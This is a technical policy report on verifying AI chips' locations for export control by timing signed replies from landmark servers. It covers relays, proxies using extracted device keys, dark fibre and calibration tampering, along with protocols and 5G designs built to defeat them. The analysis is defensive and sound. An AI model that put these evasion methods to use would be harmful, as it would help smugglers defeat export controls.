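# Delay-based location verification of AI chips when chip signatures can be forged

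## What the location check measures and what the signature adds

Delay-based location verification checks over a network whether a chip is near where its owner says it is. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives soon enough must have come from nearby. The main proposed use is export control. The United States restricts the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers buy them through third countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found Nvidia chips worth $1 billion secretly reached China within three months.

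A distributor legally sells a chip, chip X, to a data centre in a permitted country, and a registry records the address. The buyer then ships it to another data centre 3,000 km away, in a country where US rules forbid it, which makes it a diverted chip. A landmark a few kilometres from the registered address sends chip X a challenge, which is a long random number that nobody has seen before. The landmark measures the round-trip time, from when the challenge leaves to when the reply arrives. The chip passes if this time is no longer than a limit the verifier fixed beforehand.

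Light takes 20 ms to travel 3,000 km and back in a vacuum, and about 30 ms in optical fibre, where it moves at roughly two-thirds of the speed. A message to a machine in the same city can return in a millisecond or two. With a time limit of 5 ms, chip X cannot pass from its new location, however good its connection. In practice, indirect cable routes and queues at routers add delay, so choosing the limit takes more care than this. The chip also has to be switched on and online. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that the method would miss a diversion in transit, before anyone has installed the chip.

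Both of those accounts draw on *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It divides the check into a distance measurement and a "cryptographic proof of identity".

### How a chip signs its reply

A fast reply shows that some machine is nearby, but not which one. A cheap computer in the permitted city could answer every challenge meant for chip X, so each reply has to include a digital signature that only chip X can produce.

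Each chip has a private key and a public key, which are mathematically linked numbers. The private key, or device key, is unique to the chip and should never leave it, but anyone can have the public key. The chip uses the device key and the challenge to compute a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can test whether a signature was computed from the matching device key and that challenge, and the test reveals nothing about the device key. A recording of yesterday's reply fails the test because its signature was computed from yesterday's random challenge.

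The verifier still has to know that this public key belongs to chip X. To show this, the manufacturer issues a certificate, a file that identifies the chip, contains its public key and carries the manufacturer's signature. Nvidia, for example, runs a public web service where a verifier can fetch the certificates its devices use.

An attestation is a signed statement by which a chip proves its identity and state, such as which software it is running, to someone at a distance. For a location check, the identity matters most. IAPS compares this to how phone networks check each handset's unique number, the IMEI, against a list of stolen handsets. The comparison is useful mainly for showing how chips differ from phones. A phone transmits its IMEI, so anyone who learns the number can repeat it, whereas a chip transmits only signatures and keeps its device key inside.

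### Two claims in every pass

When chip X passes, the verifier accepts two claims at once, and they rest on different grounds.

The distance claim is that something within a certain radius of the landmark received the challenge and answered it. It depends on the speed of light and on the landmark accurately measuring and reporting the response time. IAPS notes that no attacker can physically beat a bound calculated from the speed of light in a vacuum, whatever cable or radio link they use. A fast enough reply supports the claim, but a slow one may come from a distant chip or from a nearby chip on a congested line, so it does not by itself show whether the owner has complied.

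The identity claim is that chip X answered. A valid signature shows that the signer had chip X's device key. To conclude that the signer was chip X, the verifier must also assume that no other machine has the key. IAPS assumes that the chip can "keep its secret key and other information confidential from adversaries". It leaves the open questions about the cryptography to future research and concentrates on timing.

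The attacks it analyses reflect that choice. An owner can slow the replies down, speed them up over private fibre, do either for selected landmarks only, or take over a landmark and falsify its readings. All of these attacks tamper with the measurement of time, and none involves forging a signature. The evasion methods that Avellar and Grunewald describe two years later come from the same list.

To keep passing the location check, the owner of the diverted chip can leave a machine in the permitted city to receive the challenges. What that machine can do depends on where the device key is.

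If the key is still only inside chip X, the machine has to act as a relay, forwarding each challenge 3,000 km to chip X and passing the signature back to the landmark. The identity claim is then true, since chip X did answer. But the signal has travelled 6,000 km, so the reply arrives after 20 ms at the earliest. A relay can succeed only if its added delay fits within the slack, the gap between the time limit and the fastest honest reply. In this example the slack might be enough for a relay over a few hundred kilometres, but it is too small for 3,000 km.

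If the owner has recovered chip X's key, the machine can work as a proxy. It signs the challenge with a copy of the key and replies in a millisecond or two without contacting chip X. The check then gives a correct limit on the proxy's distance but misidentifies the proxy as chip X, because the signature is valid and the check cannot distinguish between two holders of the same key. Anyone who diverts a chip also has physical access to it, which makes key extraction possible.

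| What answers the landmark | Round-trip time | Signature | Where chip X is | Result with a 5 ms limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip X itself | 1–2 ms | Valid | At its registered address | Pass |
| A nearby machine without the key | 1–2 ms | Invalid | Unknown | Fail |
| A relay | At least 20 ms | Valid | 3,000 km away | Fail |
| A proxy | 1–2 ms | Valid | 3,000 km away | Pass |

(The times are illustrative and leave out the time that signing takes.)

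Smugglers have allegedly tried the same substitution with replica servers. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. In the alleged scheme, non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers stood in at inspections for equipment that was already in China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest cryptographic attestation by a powered-on chip as a stronger test than reading serial numbers. This would immediately expose an empty replica, but not one containing a copy of the right device key, since a key that can be copied is no better evidence of identity than a label.

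### Why not GPS or internet addresses

Delay is the least precise of the available methods. IAPS puts the precision of GPS at about 3 to 100 m in most cases, methods based on mobile masts or wireless networks at 50 to 500 m in most cities, and delay at 10 to 1,000 km. IAPS chose delay because the more precise methods are easy to fool.

With GPS, the chip would work out its own position from satellite signals and report it. Civilian GPS signals carry no encryption, and researchers have built a device that imitates them for about $200. In 2013 a team from the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course, and the ship's instruments showed nothing wrong. A signature would not prevent this, because a chip whose key is safe would still sign the false position its receiver calculated. The signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data centre,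 as Transformer notes. Some receivers resist false signals, but they typically need extra antennas or other hardware that an AI chip has little room for. Encrypted satellite signals are mostly reserved for armed forces.

An internet address shows which network a message came from, and public records link networks to places. An owner can change the apparent address by routing traffic through a server somewhere else. IAPS cites one demonstrated attack on this family of methods that cost under $120. Relaying traffic through a server in another city hides the sender's address but adds delay, which makes a timing check harder to pass.

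The coarse result is good enough for export control because the verifier only needs to know that chip X is outside certain countries, and one landmark at a suitable distance from their borders can show that. The method probably needs no new hardware on the chip. IAPS expects the check to deter owners who fear detection, but says that even the best delay-based methods will not be sufficient in every case against covert or openly hostile adversaries. IAPS assumed that the keys were safe when it made that judgement.

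### Where the technology and the law stood at the end of November 2026

A prototype of the location check has run on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, though Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. According to Transformer, the demonstration used rented Google Cloud Run servers as landmarks, which suggests that a verifier could start with existing infrastructure. A dedicated network would cost little compared with the chips. IAPS estimated that it would take 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually.

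Nvidia's own location software became public in December 2025. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the company had privately demonstrated an optional update that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The feature was to appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, which includes the H100. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* relayed a description of the estimate as about as accurate as an IP address lookup. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs thought the software unlikely to do much against smuggling, because it could not switch a chip off and customers installed it themselves, so an operator with something to hide could decline to use it.

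That has since begun to change. Nvidia made the service generally available on 11 May under the name Fleet Intelligence (Nvidia, 2026). The customer installs an open-source program on the servers that house the chips, and the program sends measurements to Nvidia's cloud and uses the company's attestation software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that later in the year Nvidia began to require enrolment from Southeast Asian computing firms that wanted to be official cloud partners. Enrolment stayed voluntary for everyone else. On 30 November, the day before its chief executive was due to meet committees of Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neocloud" providers (firms that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. It said the service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre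 chips.

The announcement describes a tool with which customers can verify the "identity and location" of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. There is little public detail on either. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or exactly how the audits will establish location. It also reports that the service includes cryptographic attestation for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, but only monitoring for Hopper chips. If that is right, Fleet Intelligence provides no signature to support the identity of an enrolled H100, which is a Hopper chip, even though the prototype used H100s.

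Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". It does not prescribe a timing check. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) lists about four options, including periodic on-site audits and location checks by ping. This is a forum post that quotes the bill's text, but its author disclaims any legal experience. Commerce would choose among the options, and requiring one would satisfy the bill.

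Industry has given two accounts of whether the timing option would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's people had told him privately that of course they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Foster's account is second-hand, and he says nothing was in writing, but the H100 prototype and Nvidia's own product make it easy to believe.

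By mid-November the Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill, with a final text expected in December. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, eight days after a Senate vote to open debate failed. The year allotted to Commerce would begin only after both chambers approved a common text and the president signed it.

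## Setting the time limit and turning it into a distance

Suppose for now that chip X's device key has never left the chip. A valid signature on a fresh challenge then means the challenge reached chip X and the answer came back from there. Any distance the verifier calculates from the round-trip time is therefore a distance to chip X itself, even if a relay handled the messages.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

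The challenge travels from the landmark to the chip and the reply travels back, so the signal covers the distance between them at least twice. At speed v, a signal can cover at most v × t in a round-trip time t. Therefore:

distance ≤ v × t / 2

Half the round-trip time is an upper limit on the straight-line travel time even if the reply takes a slower route than the challenge, because neither leg can be shorter than the straight line. The chip does not need a clock, since the landmark records both when it sends the challenge and when it receives the reply.

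Light travels 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore corresponds to a one-way distance of 150 km in a vacuum or about 100 km in fibre.

IAPS uses the fibre speed in its basic formula because nearly all long-distance internet traffic runs through fibre. But the owner of a diverted chip could instead use radio links or lasers between satellites, which carry signals at close to the vacuum speed. IAPS thinks this would take far more effort than renting fibre, and that switching from fibre to laser and back might use up the time gained. That is probably right for most smugglers, but it is a judgement about engineering and motive, and only the vacuum speed gives a limit that holds whatever the owner builds.

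Using the vacuum speed makes the verifier reject some honest chips. If restricted territory begins 1,000 km from the landmark, a signal travelling at the vacuum speed can get there and back in 6.7 ms, so the verifier has to reject any slower reply. At the fibre speed the same trip takes 10 ms. A chip in the permitted city whose replies take 8 ms, perhaps because its internet provider sends traffic through a distant exchange, would therefore fail the vacuum limit even though it meets the fibre one. After what it calls a moderate amount of experimentation with real landmark timings, IAPS expected honest chips to fail the vacuum test quite often, "perhaps even in more than 50% of cases".

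Internet routes explain much of this. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to a server in New York, about 7,500 km away, and found that it travelled 11,050 km via Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 ms, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is.

### A limit for chip X

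The earlier figure of a millisecond or two for a machine in the same city left out delays from busy routers and the time the chip takes to sign. Suppose that with those included, honest replies from chip X's registered address take 3 to 5 ms. The verifier sets the time limit T at 5 ms, and restricted territory begins 1,000 km from the landmark.

A limit below 5 ms would fail some honest replies, and a limit above 6.7 ms could pass a chip in restricted territory. With a 5 ms limit, a pass means that chip X is within 750 km of the landmark and at least 250 km from restricted territory. A chip 3,000 km away would fail because its reply would take at least 20 ms.

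The range between the two constraints can be empty. If honest replies took 8 ms, no limit would both pass them and exclude restricted territory at the vacuum speed. The verifier would need a closer landmark, or would have to accept the weaker fibre assumption. How much room there is depends on geography:

| Distance to rule out | Highest limit at the vacuum speed | Highest limit at the fibre speed |
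|---|---|---|
| 100 km (Gdańsk to Kaliningrad, Russia) | 0.67 ms | 1 ms |
| 600 km (Seoul to Qingdao, China) | 4 ms | 6 ms |
| 1,000 km (the running example) | 6.7 ms | 10 ms |
| 3,000 km | 20 ms | 30 ms |

Chip X would fail the check in Gdańsk even at its registered address, because its fastest honest reply takes 3 ms. A check there needs a landmark very close to the chip and a very fast network path between them.

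### Slack and the hideable relay

The 750 km radius allows for a signal that nothing slows down, and a real relay will usually do worse. Suppose the owner leaves a relay at the registered address and connects it by fibre to chip X, now d km away. Every reply then takes as long as an honest reply would, plus the time for the extra trip out and back, which is 2d/c_f, where c_f is the speed of light in fibre. Let T_min be the fastest honest reply. The relay can pass if:

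T_min + 2d/c_f ≤ T

Solving for d gives the longest relay that fits:

d = c_f(T − T_min)/2

The term in brackets is the slack. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to estimate the "hideable relay distance", which is 100 km for every millisecond of slack. Chip X's verifier has 2 ms of slack, so the owner can hide a relay distance of about 200 km.

Rajaraman and colleagues call the result an empirical estimate, not a security guarantee. It assumes that everything else on the path runs at its fastest. In a typical round some router will be busy, so a relay over the full 200 km would usually fail. The formula also assumes that the owner cannot beat the 3 ms that an honest reply needs at best. Some of that time comes from detours and equipment between the landmark and the registered address, and an owner who finds a quicker path can use the time saved to relay farther.

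| How the signal travels | Farthest chip X can be and still answer in 5 ms |
|---|---|
| Ordinary path to a relay, then fibre | About 200 km beyond the relay |
| Straight fibre from landmark to chip, with no other delay | 500 km from the landmark |
| Straight line at the vacuum speed, with no other delay | 750 km from the landmark |

None of these distances reaches restricted territory, which is 1,000 km away. The verifier should use the 750 km figure to decide whether the limit is safe, and the 200 km figure to judge how much distance an ordinary relay could hide.

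### Slowing replies down and speeding them up

Anyone can delay a chip's reply. According to IAPS, Gill and colleagues showed in 2010 that added delay could shift a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Their attack worked on systems that estimate a position from delays. Chip X's verifier only checks whether the reply came within 5 ms, so added delay can turn a pass into a failure but never the reverse.

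This holds only if the verifier treats a late reply as a failure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the regulator assume a chip is in a restricted location unless the measurements rule that out. Some published methods instead accept a chip as long as its claimed address lies somewhere inside the region that the delays allow. The owner of a chip in Kaliningrad that is registered in Gdańsk could beat such a method by delaying the chip's replies until the region covered both cities.

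Speeding replies up is harder but is the more serious threat. The usual method is to lease dark fibre, which is spare cable that the customer runs with its own equipment. It avoids the queues and detours of the public internet. IAPS estimated that one strand costs between $100 and $1,500 per mile per month, so the 200 km relay in the example would cost roughly $12,000 to $190,000 a month. Challenges and replies are tiny, so one strand could serve a whole data centre of diverted chips. An owner who already leases a line could add this traffic at almost no extra cost.

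Private fibre can defeat a time limit that a verifier has relaxed because public traffic is usually slow, but not one calculated from the speed of light in glass or in a vacuum. IAPS found that researchers mostly assume, often without saying so, that nobody will use private lines, so it found no calculation of how much time an owner could save with one. O'Gara and colleagues suggest taking many measurements from many landmarks, which makes it harder for an adversary to fake one consistent location. This helps if the chip must meet the limits for several landmarks at once. If meeting the limit for one landmark is enough, the owner needs only one fast line to that landmark, and repeated measurements over it will all be fast.

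### Tokyo, Shanghai and a landmark in Osaka

IAPS gives an example using real timings between data centres. A Japanese company buys a controlled chip and installs it in Tokyo. The nearest landmark is in Osaka, and a signal takes 4.665 ms to reach it one way. At the fibre speed, the chip can be no more than 933 km from Osaka, so IAPS concludes that it is implausible for the chip to be in China. In a second version, the company resells the chip to a restricted firm in Shanghai. The one-way time rises to 24.24 ms and the radius to 4,848 km. China is now well within that radius, so the regulator has grounds to investigate.

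The round-trip times are double these, at 9.3 ms for Tokyo and 48.5 ms for Shanghai. A limit of 10 ms would separate them with nearly 40 ms to spare, but most of that margin comes from slow public routes. A perfectly straight private fibre covering the roughly 1,360 km between Osaka and Shanghai would cut the round trip to 13.6 ms. The diverted chip would still exceed the limit, but its round trip would be only about 4 ms longer than the Tokyo chip's.

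If signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the verifier can't tell the two cases apart. A signal could go from Osaka to Shanghai and back in 9.1 ms, slightly less than the honest chip in Tokyo needs, so a verifier who wanted a physical guarantee would have to fail the Tokyo chip. The 933 km circle also includes part of North Korea. IAPS discounts this because North Korea is so poorly connected that a chip there could hardly reach Osaka in under 5 ms, but this too is a judgement about networks rather than physics.

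A landmark in Tokyo would solve most of this. The verifier could then set a limit of a few milliseconds and keep a wide margin, even assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. The case study omits a landmark there only for the sake of the exercise.

### Where the landmarks go and what they cost

Under IAPS's placement rule, which follows from the bound, a landmark covers a location if a chip there would reply fast enough to keep the whole circle out of restricted territory. Restricted countries are far from North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, so several landmarks for each region would probably be enough. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia need about one for each major city or subregion.

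On that basis, IAPS thought several dozen landmarks would be enough for the whole world. It roughly estimated that each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, so running fifty would cost at most $325,000 a year. The earlier figure of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year was far higher because it assumed more servers and a higher price for each. Avellar and Grunewald also include up to $1 million for developing the chip's firmware. Either network is cheap enough that cost should not determine how densely to place landmarks near a border.

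The servers' network connections matter as much as their positions. An implementation outline with no named author, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on the IAPS report and recommends renting servers in data centres that link directly to the chip owners' internet providers. Some cloud companies carry traffic over their own private networks, which can add delay. In countries with less developed infrastructure, providers may send even domestic traffic abroad and back. Both problems lengthen the reply times of honest chips, so the verifier has to either raise the time limit or fail those chips.

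More landmarks also give an attacker more servers to break into, and those in or near a restricted country are the most exposed. IAPS's 2024 report cites a study by Jiang and colleagues in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the estimated position by about 700 km. A check that uses only one landmark is even more vulnerable, because whoever controls that server can report any response time they choose.

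### Calibration and repeated pings

To set a time limit, the verifier has to know how long honest replies take. The implementation outline proposes that landmarks at known positions ping one another, so that each pair yields one delay and one true distance. With enough pairs, the verifier can draw a curve that gives the greatest likely distance for any delay, placed so that about 95% of the pairs fall below it.

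Such a curve gives tighter distances than the speed of light does, but it describes normal traffic. About one honest pair in twenty is farther apart than the curve allows, and an owner with private fibre can deliberately place a diverted chip among those exceptions. The curve can help flag chips for further checks, but the speed of light should still set the highest limit that the verifier accepts.

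The outline takes this method from *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a protocol designed to work even when some landmarks report false times. With 450 landmarks, *BFT-PoLoc* placed about 45% of honest machines within 100 km of their claimed location and about 95% within 1,000 km. The outline also cites VerLoc (Kohls and Diaz, 2022), which achieved accuracy within 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 machines. More than half the machines in *BFT-PoLoc* missed the 100 km mark, so its results don't support the outline's description of the two systems as similarly precise. Chips that are this hard to locate would need a landmark nearby.

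Congestion can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so the fastest of several replies is the best guide to the length of the path. The outline suggests sending about 20 pings in a row and keeping only the minimum time, which removes much of the noise. This does not weaken the distance bound, since one fast signed reply is enough to show that the chip was close when it answered.

A verifier that uses the fastest of several replies also has to lower the time limit. Suppose single replies from chip X take between 3 and 5 ms, but the fastest of 20 always takes between 3 and 3.5 ms. If the verifier keeps the limit at 5 ms, a relay has 20 chances to reply in time. Lowering the limit to 3.5 ms cuts the slack from 2 ms to 0.5 ms and the distance a relay can hide from 200 km to 50 km, while an honest chip passes as often as before.

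Network conditions can also stay bad for longer than it takes to send 20 pings. The outline recommends comparing results over hours or days and flagging a chip only when the suspicious readings form a consistent pattern. Records of the route the messages took can help explain why a chip's replies were slow before anyone opens an investigation.

Added delay can help the owner only during calibration. If the verifier bases the limit on replies from the owner's own site, the owner can delay those replies and then answer at full speed once the limit is set. Each millisecond this adds to the limit lets a chip be another 100 km away without being detected. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an adversary could manipulate calibration, more easily with an internet provider's help, and Rajaraman and colleagues leave open how to calibrate without the owner's interference. The verifier can still reduce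 the risk by capping the limit, in the running example at 6.7 ms, because above that a chip in restricted territory could pass.

### How small the slack could become

On the public internet, a signed reply passes through the host computer's software, its network card and a series of routers before it reaches the landmark, and each adds a varying delay. Rajaraman and colleagues propose bypassing most of these steps with a 5G radio inside the chip's package. The landmark would be the base station of a private 5G cell at the data centre, run by a licensed carrier so that the chip's owner does not control it.

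They simulated the timing on two 5G configurations. The first, default 5G, is the broadband service that most public cells run. The second, 5G CATS, used settings from a low-latency service meant for uses such as industrial control. They simulated 20 cells for each configuration, with 1,000 rounds per cell. They set the time limit so that an honest chip would fail about one round in a thousand, then added fibre relays of different lengths.

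| | Default 5G | 5G CATS |
|---|---|---|
| Median honest round-trip time | 40.25 ms | 3.92 ms |
| Time limit | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Slack | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Hideable relay according to the formula | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Rounds rejected with a 250 km relay | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| Rounds rejected with a 1,000 km relay | 0.4% | 100% |
| Distance from which every relayed round failed | 2,000 km | 300 km |

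The formula agrees well with the simulated relays for 5G CATS. For default 5G, it gives almost twice the distance at which every relay failed, partly because the fastest honest reply time is based on two unusually quick rounds out of 20,000. If the slack is measured from the first percentile of honest reply times instead, it is 29.15 ms for default 5G and 2.51 ms for 5G CATS, still more than a tenfold difference.

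Default 5G does badly because a chip on that network can transmit only once every 10 ms. A relay that delays the challenge by a few milliseconds often doesn't make the reply any later, since the chip can still send it in the same slot. A relay of 750 km should add 7.5 ms, but it added less than 1 ms to the median, so a verifier who watched for a rise in the typical reply time would have missed it. Shorter slots mask less of the delay. In the low-latency configuration, the estimated relay distance fell from 973 km with 1 ms slots to 260 km with 0.25 ms slots.

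Placing 1,000 km of fibre between the verifier's server and the cell raised the limit from 5.72 ms to 15.95 ms but barely changed the slack, which was 2.62 ms. An ordinary relay could therefore hide no more than before. However, the physical guarantee weakened from a radius of about 860 km around the server to about 2,400 km, and an owner who found a faster path than that fibre could use the time saved to keep the chip farther away.

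Rajaraman and colleagues also asked how far the server could be from the chip before an ideal attacker 3,000 km away, who can answer in 20 ms, could beat the limit. For 5G CATS the answer was 1,410 km. They read off 291 to 619 km for PowerCATS, an earlier design that times signals sent over the power line, from its published curves. Default 5G failed at every distance because its limit is already above 20 ms. The comparison with PowerCATS is loose because its curves come from a formula that assumes no queues, while the 5G figures come from simulated traffic.

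Repeated testing can expose a relay short enough to pass most rounds. Rajaraman and colleagues flag any chip that fails 9 or more of its last 1,000 rounds. When they replayed the simulated timings, this rule caught all 20 relayed chips at 100 km, typically after 374 rounds, and 14 of 20 at 50 km. It flagged none of the 20 honest chips, but they had fitted the limits to the same rounds, and 20 chips are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. Counting failures works better here than keeping the fastest reply. A 250 km relay passes only 1.2% of rounds, but keeping the fastest of 20 replies would give it about a one in five chance of passing if the rounds are independent.

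These results are for an idle simulated cell with one chip 300 m from the base station and a clear line of sight. A real data centre might have thousands of chips competing for the same radio, and nobody has yet evaluated how many a cell could check. The simulator also lacked two features of low-latency 5G that should make replies faster. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore do not claim that their numbers are an upper or lower bound for a real cell. The design also needs a new radio in every chip package, so it cannot verify the H100s and Blackwell chips that exporters have already shipped. For those, the verifier has to use internet delays and accept whatever slack they leave.

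## Attaching the signature to the timed reply

A landmark could time an ordinary ping and then ask chip X for a signed statement. Both checks can succeed while chip X is 3,000 km away with its key intact. A cheap machine in the permitted city returns the ping in 2 ms, and chip X signs the statement whenever the request reaches it. The landmark then has a fast reply and a valid signature, but no evidence that they came from the same place.

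To prevent this, the timed reply has to depend on a secret that only chip X holds. The chip can sign the challenge while the clock is running. Alternatively, it can answer quickly and sign a record of the exchange afterwards, or sign once to set up a temporary key with the landmark and use that key for the timed replies.

### Signing while the clock runs

In the simplest arrangement, which O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip opens an encrypted connection to the landmark and then signs each challenge with its device key. The landmark stops the clock when the signature arrives and can verify it later, so verification adds nothing to the round-trip time.

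The timed reply is itself the signature, so a relay has to carry the challenge to chip X and wait for it to sign. The drawback is that the landmark also measures how long signing takes. Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues (2017), in *Security of Distance-Bounding*, a survey of protocols that limit how far away a device can be, write the round-trip time as:

t_m = 2t_p + t_d

Here t_p is the one-way travel time and t_d is the time the device takes to compute its reply. The distance is c(t_m − t_d)/2, where c is the signal speed, so any uncertainty in t_d makes the distance uncertain.

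The survey's example is a smart card that takes 100 ms to sign, with a variation of 0.1%, or 0.1 ms. At the speed of light, that corresponds to a distance error of 15 km (the survey prints 30,000 km by mistake). This error is far too large for a door lock or a payment card, and the survey leaves out protocols that sign inside the timed window. For export control, the error would usually be tolerable. In fibre, an extra 0.1 ms is only enough to hide a relay of 10 km.

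If the verifier leaves the signing time in the measurement, a 100 ms signature adds 15,000 km to the radius that the speed of light guarantees. If the verifier subtracts the signing time, the result is correct only if nobody can make the chip sign faster. An owner who raised the chip's clock speed by 1% would save about 1 ms, enough time for the signal to travel another 100 km of fibre each way.

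The more slowly a chip signs, the farther away someone who can forge its signature can be. Suppose the time limit allows 100 ms for signing, and the forger has a server that signs in 1 ms. That leaves 99 ms for travel, enough for 9,900 km of fibre each way. The forger then needs no machine near the landmark, so the distance claim fails along with the identity claim. When signing takes well under a millisecond, the forger has to keep a copy of the key near the landmark.

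### Answering first and signing afterwards

Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, which they presented at a conference in 1993, took the slow computation out of the timed window. Applied to a chip and a landmark, their protocol works as follows:

1. The chip picks n secret random bits, m_1 to m_n. It sends the landmark a commitment, which is a short code that fixes the bits without revealing them.
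2. The landmark sends one random bit, c_i, and starts its clock. The chip immediately returns r_i = c_i ⊕ m_i, which is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. The landmark stops the clock, and they repeat this for all n bits.
3. The chip reveals its secret bits and signs the full list of challenges and replies. The landmark checks the signature, the commitment and every reply.

Only step 2 is timed, and comparing two bits takes almost no time. The signature connects the fast replies to the device key because it covers every bit that both sides sent.

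A relay can try to save time in two ways. Its machine near the landmark can guess each reply before hearing from chip X, and it will be right half the time. It can also send chip X made-up challenges in advance, learn the secret bits and answer the real challenges correctly, but chip X then signs the made-up challenges, and each one matches the real one only half the time. As *Shedding Light on RFID Distance Bounding Protocols and Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (2009) explains, a relay's chance of passing is therefore at most (1/2)^n for n bits, or about one in a million for 20 bits. A well-known protocol by Hancke and Kuhn omits the final signature and has a bound of (3/4)^n, so it would need 48 bits to reach the same odds.

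Brands and Chaum sent single bits because a device that receives a long message can start preparing its answer before the message ends. This head start hardly matters over the internet, because a 100-byte packet takes 0.8 microseconds (µs) to send at 1 Gbit/s, and a signal travels only 240 m in that time. A landmark can therefore put a 128-bit challenge in one packet and get a 128-bit reply.

The verifier can also keep the fastest of 20 pings, because nobody can guess 128 bits and one fast reply is therefore enough. With single-bit replies, it has to use the slowest time, since a relay can guess any one of them. Each ping needs its own secret bits, because anyone who sees a challenge and its reply can work out the bits that connect them and could answer the next ping if it used the same bits.

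The secret bits need as much protection as the device key until the exchange is over. If the owner could read them out of chip X in advance, a machine near the landmark could use them to answer on time, and chip X could sign the record from 3,000 km away. Avoine and colleagues call this terrorist fraud, in which the device being checked helps an accomplice without giving away its key. To prevent it, the chip's security processor must generate the bits and compute the timed replies itself, and it must sign only records of exchanges it took part in.

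A forger can choose the secret bits, give them to a cheap machine near the landmark, and sign the record anywhere, with no time limit. Without the commitment, a distant forger could send random replies before the challenges arrived and then sign the resulting list. The commitment fixes the bits beforehand, so random replies fail and the forger needs a machine near the landmark. The timed replies therefore still show that a machine is nearby, but it may be the forger's machine rather than the chip.

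### Using a session key

The chip can also sign once and then answer many challenges with a calculation that takes less compute. Rajaraman and colleagues specify this for their 5G design. The chip and the verifier first run a key exchange, in which each sends the other a value and both compute the same secret session key. Each side signs its value with its identity key, so the verifier can confirm that chip X is at the other end.

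For each timed round, the verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip replies with a round number, its identity and the 5G cell it is using, all encrypted with AES-GCM. This symmetric method uses the same key on both sides and adds a short code that nobody can compute without that key. Encrypting the reply takes about 10 µs, which would let a relay hide at most 1 km of fibre, a negligible part of the 260 km it could hide in the simulation.

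The signature authenticates the session key, which is then used to authenticate each timed reply. This works only if the session key never leaves the chip. In the implementation outline, the chip opens a TLS connection, the encrypted session that web browsers use, before the landmarks start their pings. According to the outline, most AI chips cannot run the protocol themselves, so the host computer's processor (CPU) does it for them, but the CPU must only relay signed messages from the AI chip and must not be able to copy its credentials.

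That warning needs to cover the session key as well. If the CPU runs the TLS connection as usual, it holds the session key, and the owner controls the CPU. The owner could have chip X sign the handshake from 3,000 km away, then copy the session key to a machine near the landmark. That machine would answer every ping on time with a valid code, even though the device key never left the chip.

Someone who can forge the signature can start a session in chip X's name and answer every ping until the session ends. A session already under way is harder to take over, because in a well-designed key exchange the session key can't be derived from the device key. The forger has to start a new session, which the landmark will detect. But honest chips also start new sessions, for example after a power cut, so a new handshake does not by itself prove forgery.

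| | Sign while the clock runs | Answer first, sign afterwards | Session key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed reply | Signature on the challenge | Challenge combined with secret bits | Message with a code made from the session key |
| Computing inside the window | One signature | Almost none | About 10 µs |
| Secrets that must stay in the chip | Device key | Device key and secret bits | Device key and session key |
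| What a forger needs near the landmark | A machine with the device key, or nothing if the limit allows for slow signing | A machine with the secret bits | A machine with the session key |

### What an Nvidia GPU can sign today

Nvidia's AI graphics processing units (GPUs) have included confidential computing since the Hopper generation. This feature protects data from whoever runs the host computer, and it produces the attestations that a location check could use. Nvidia has published little about how the feature works inside the chip, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed much of it for the H100 by intercepting messages between the software and the chip and comparing them with Nvidia's patents.

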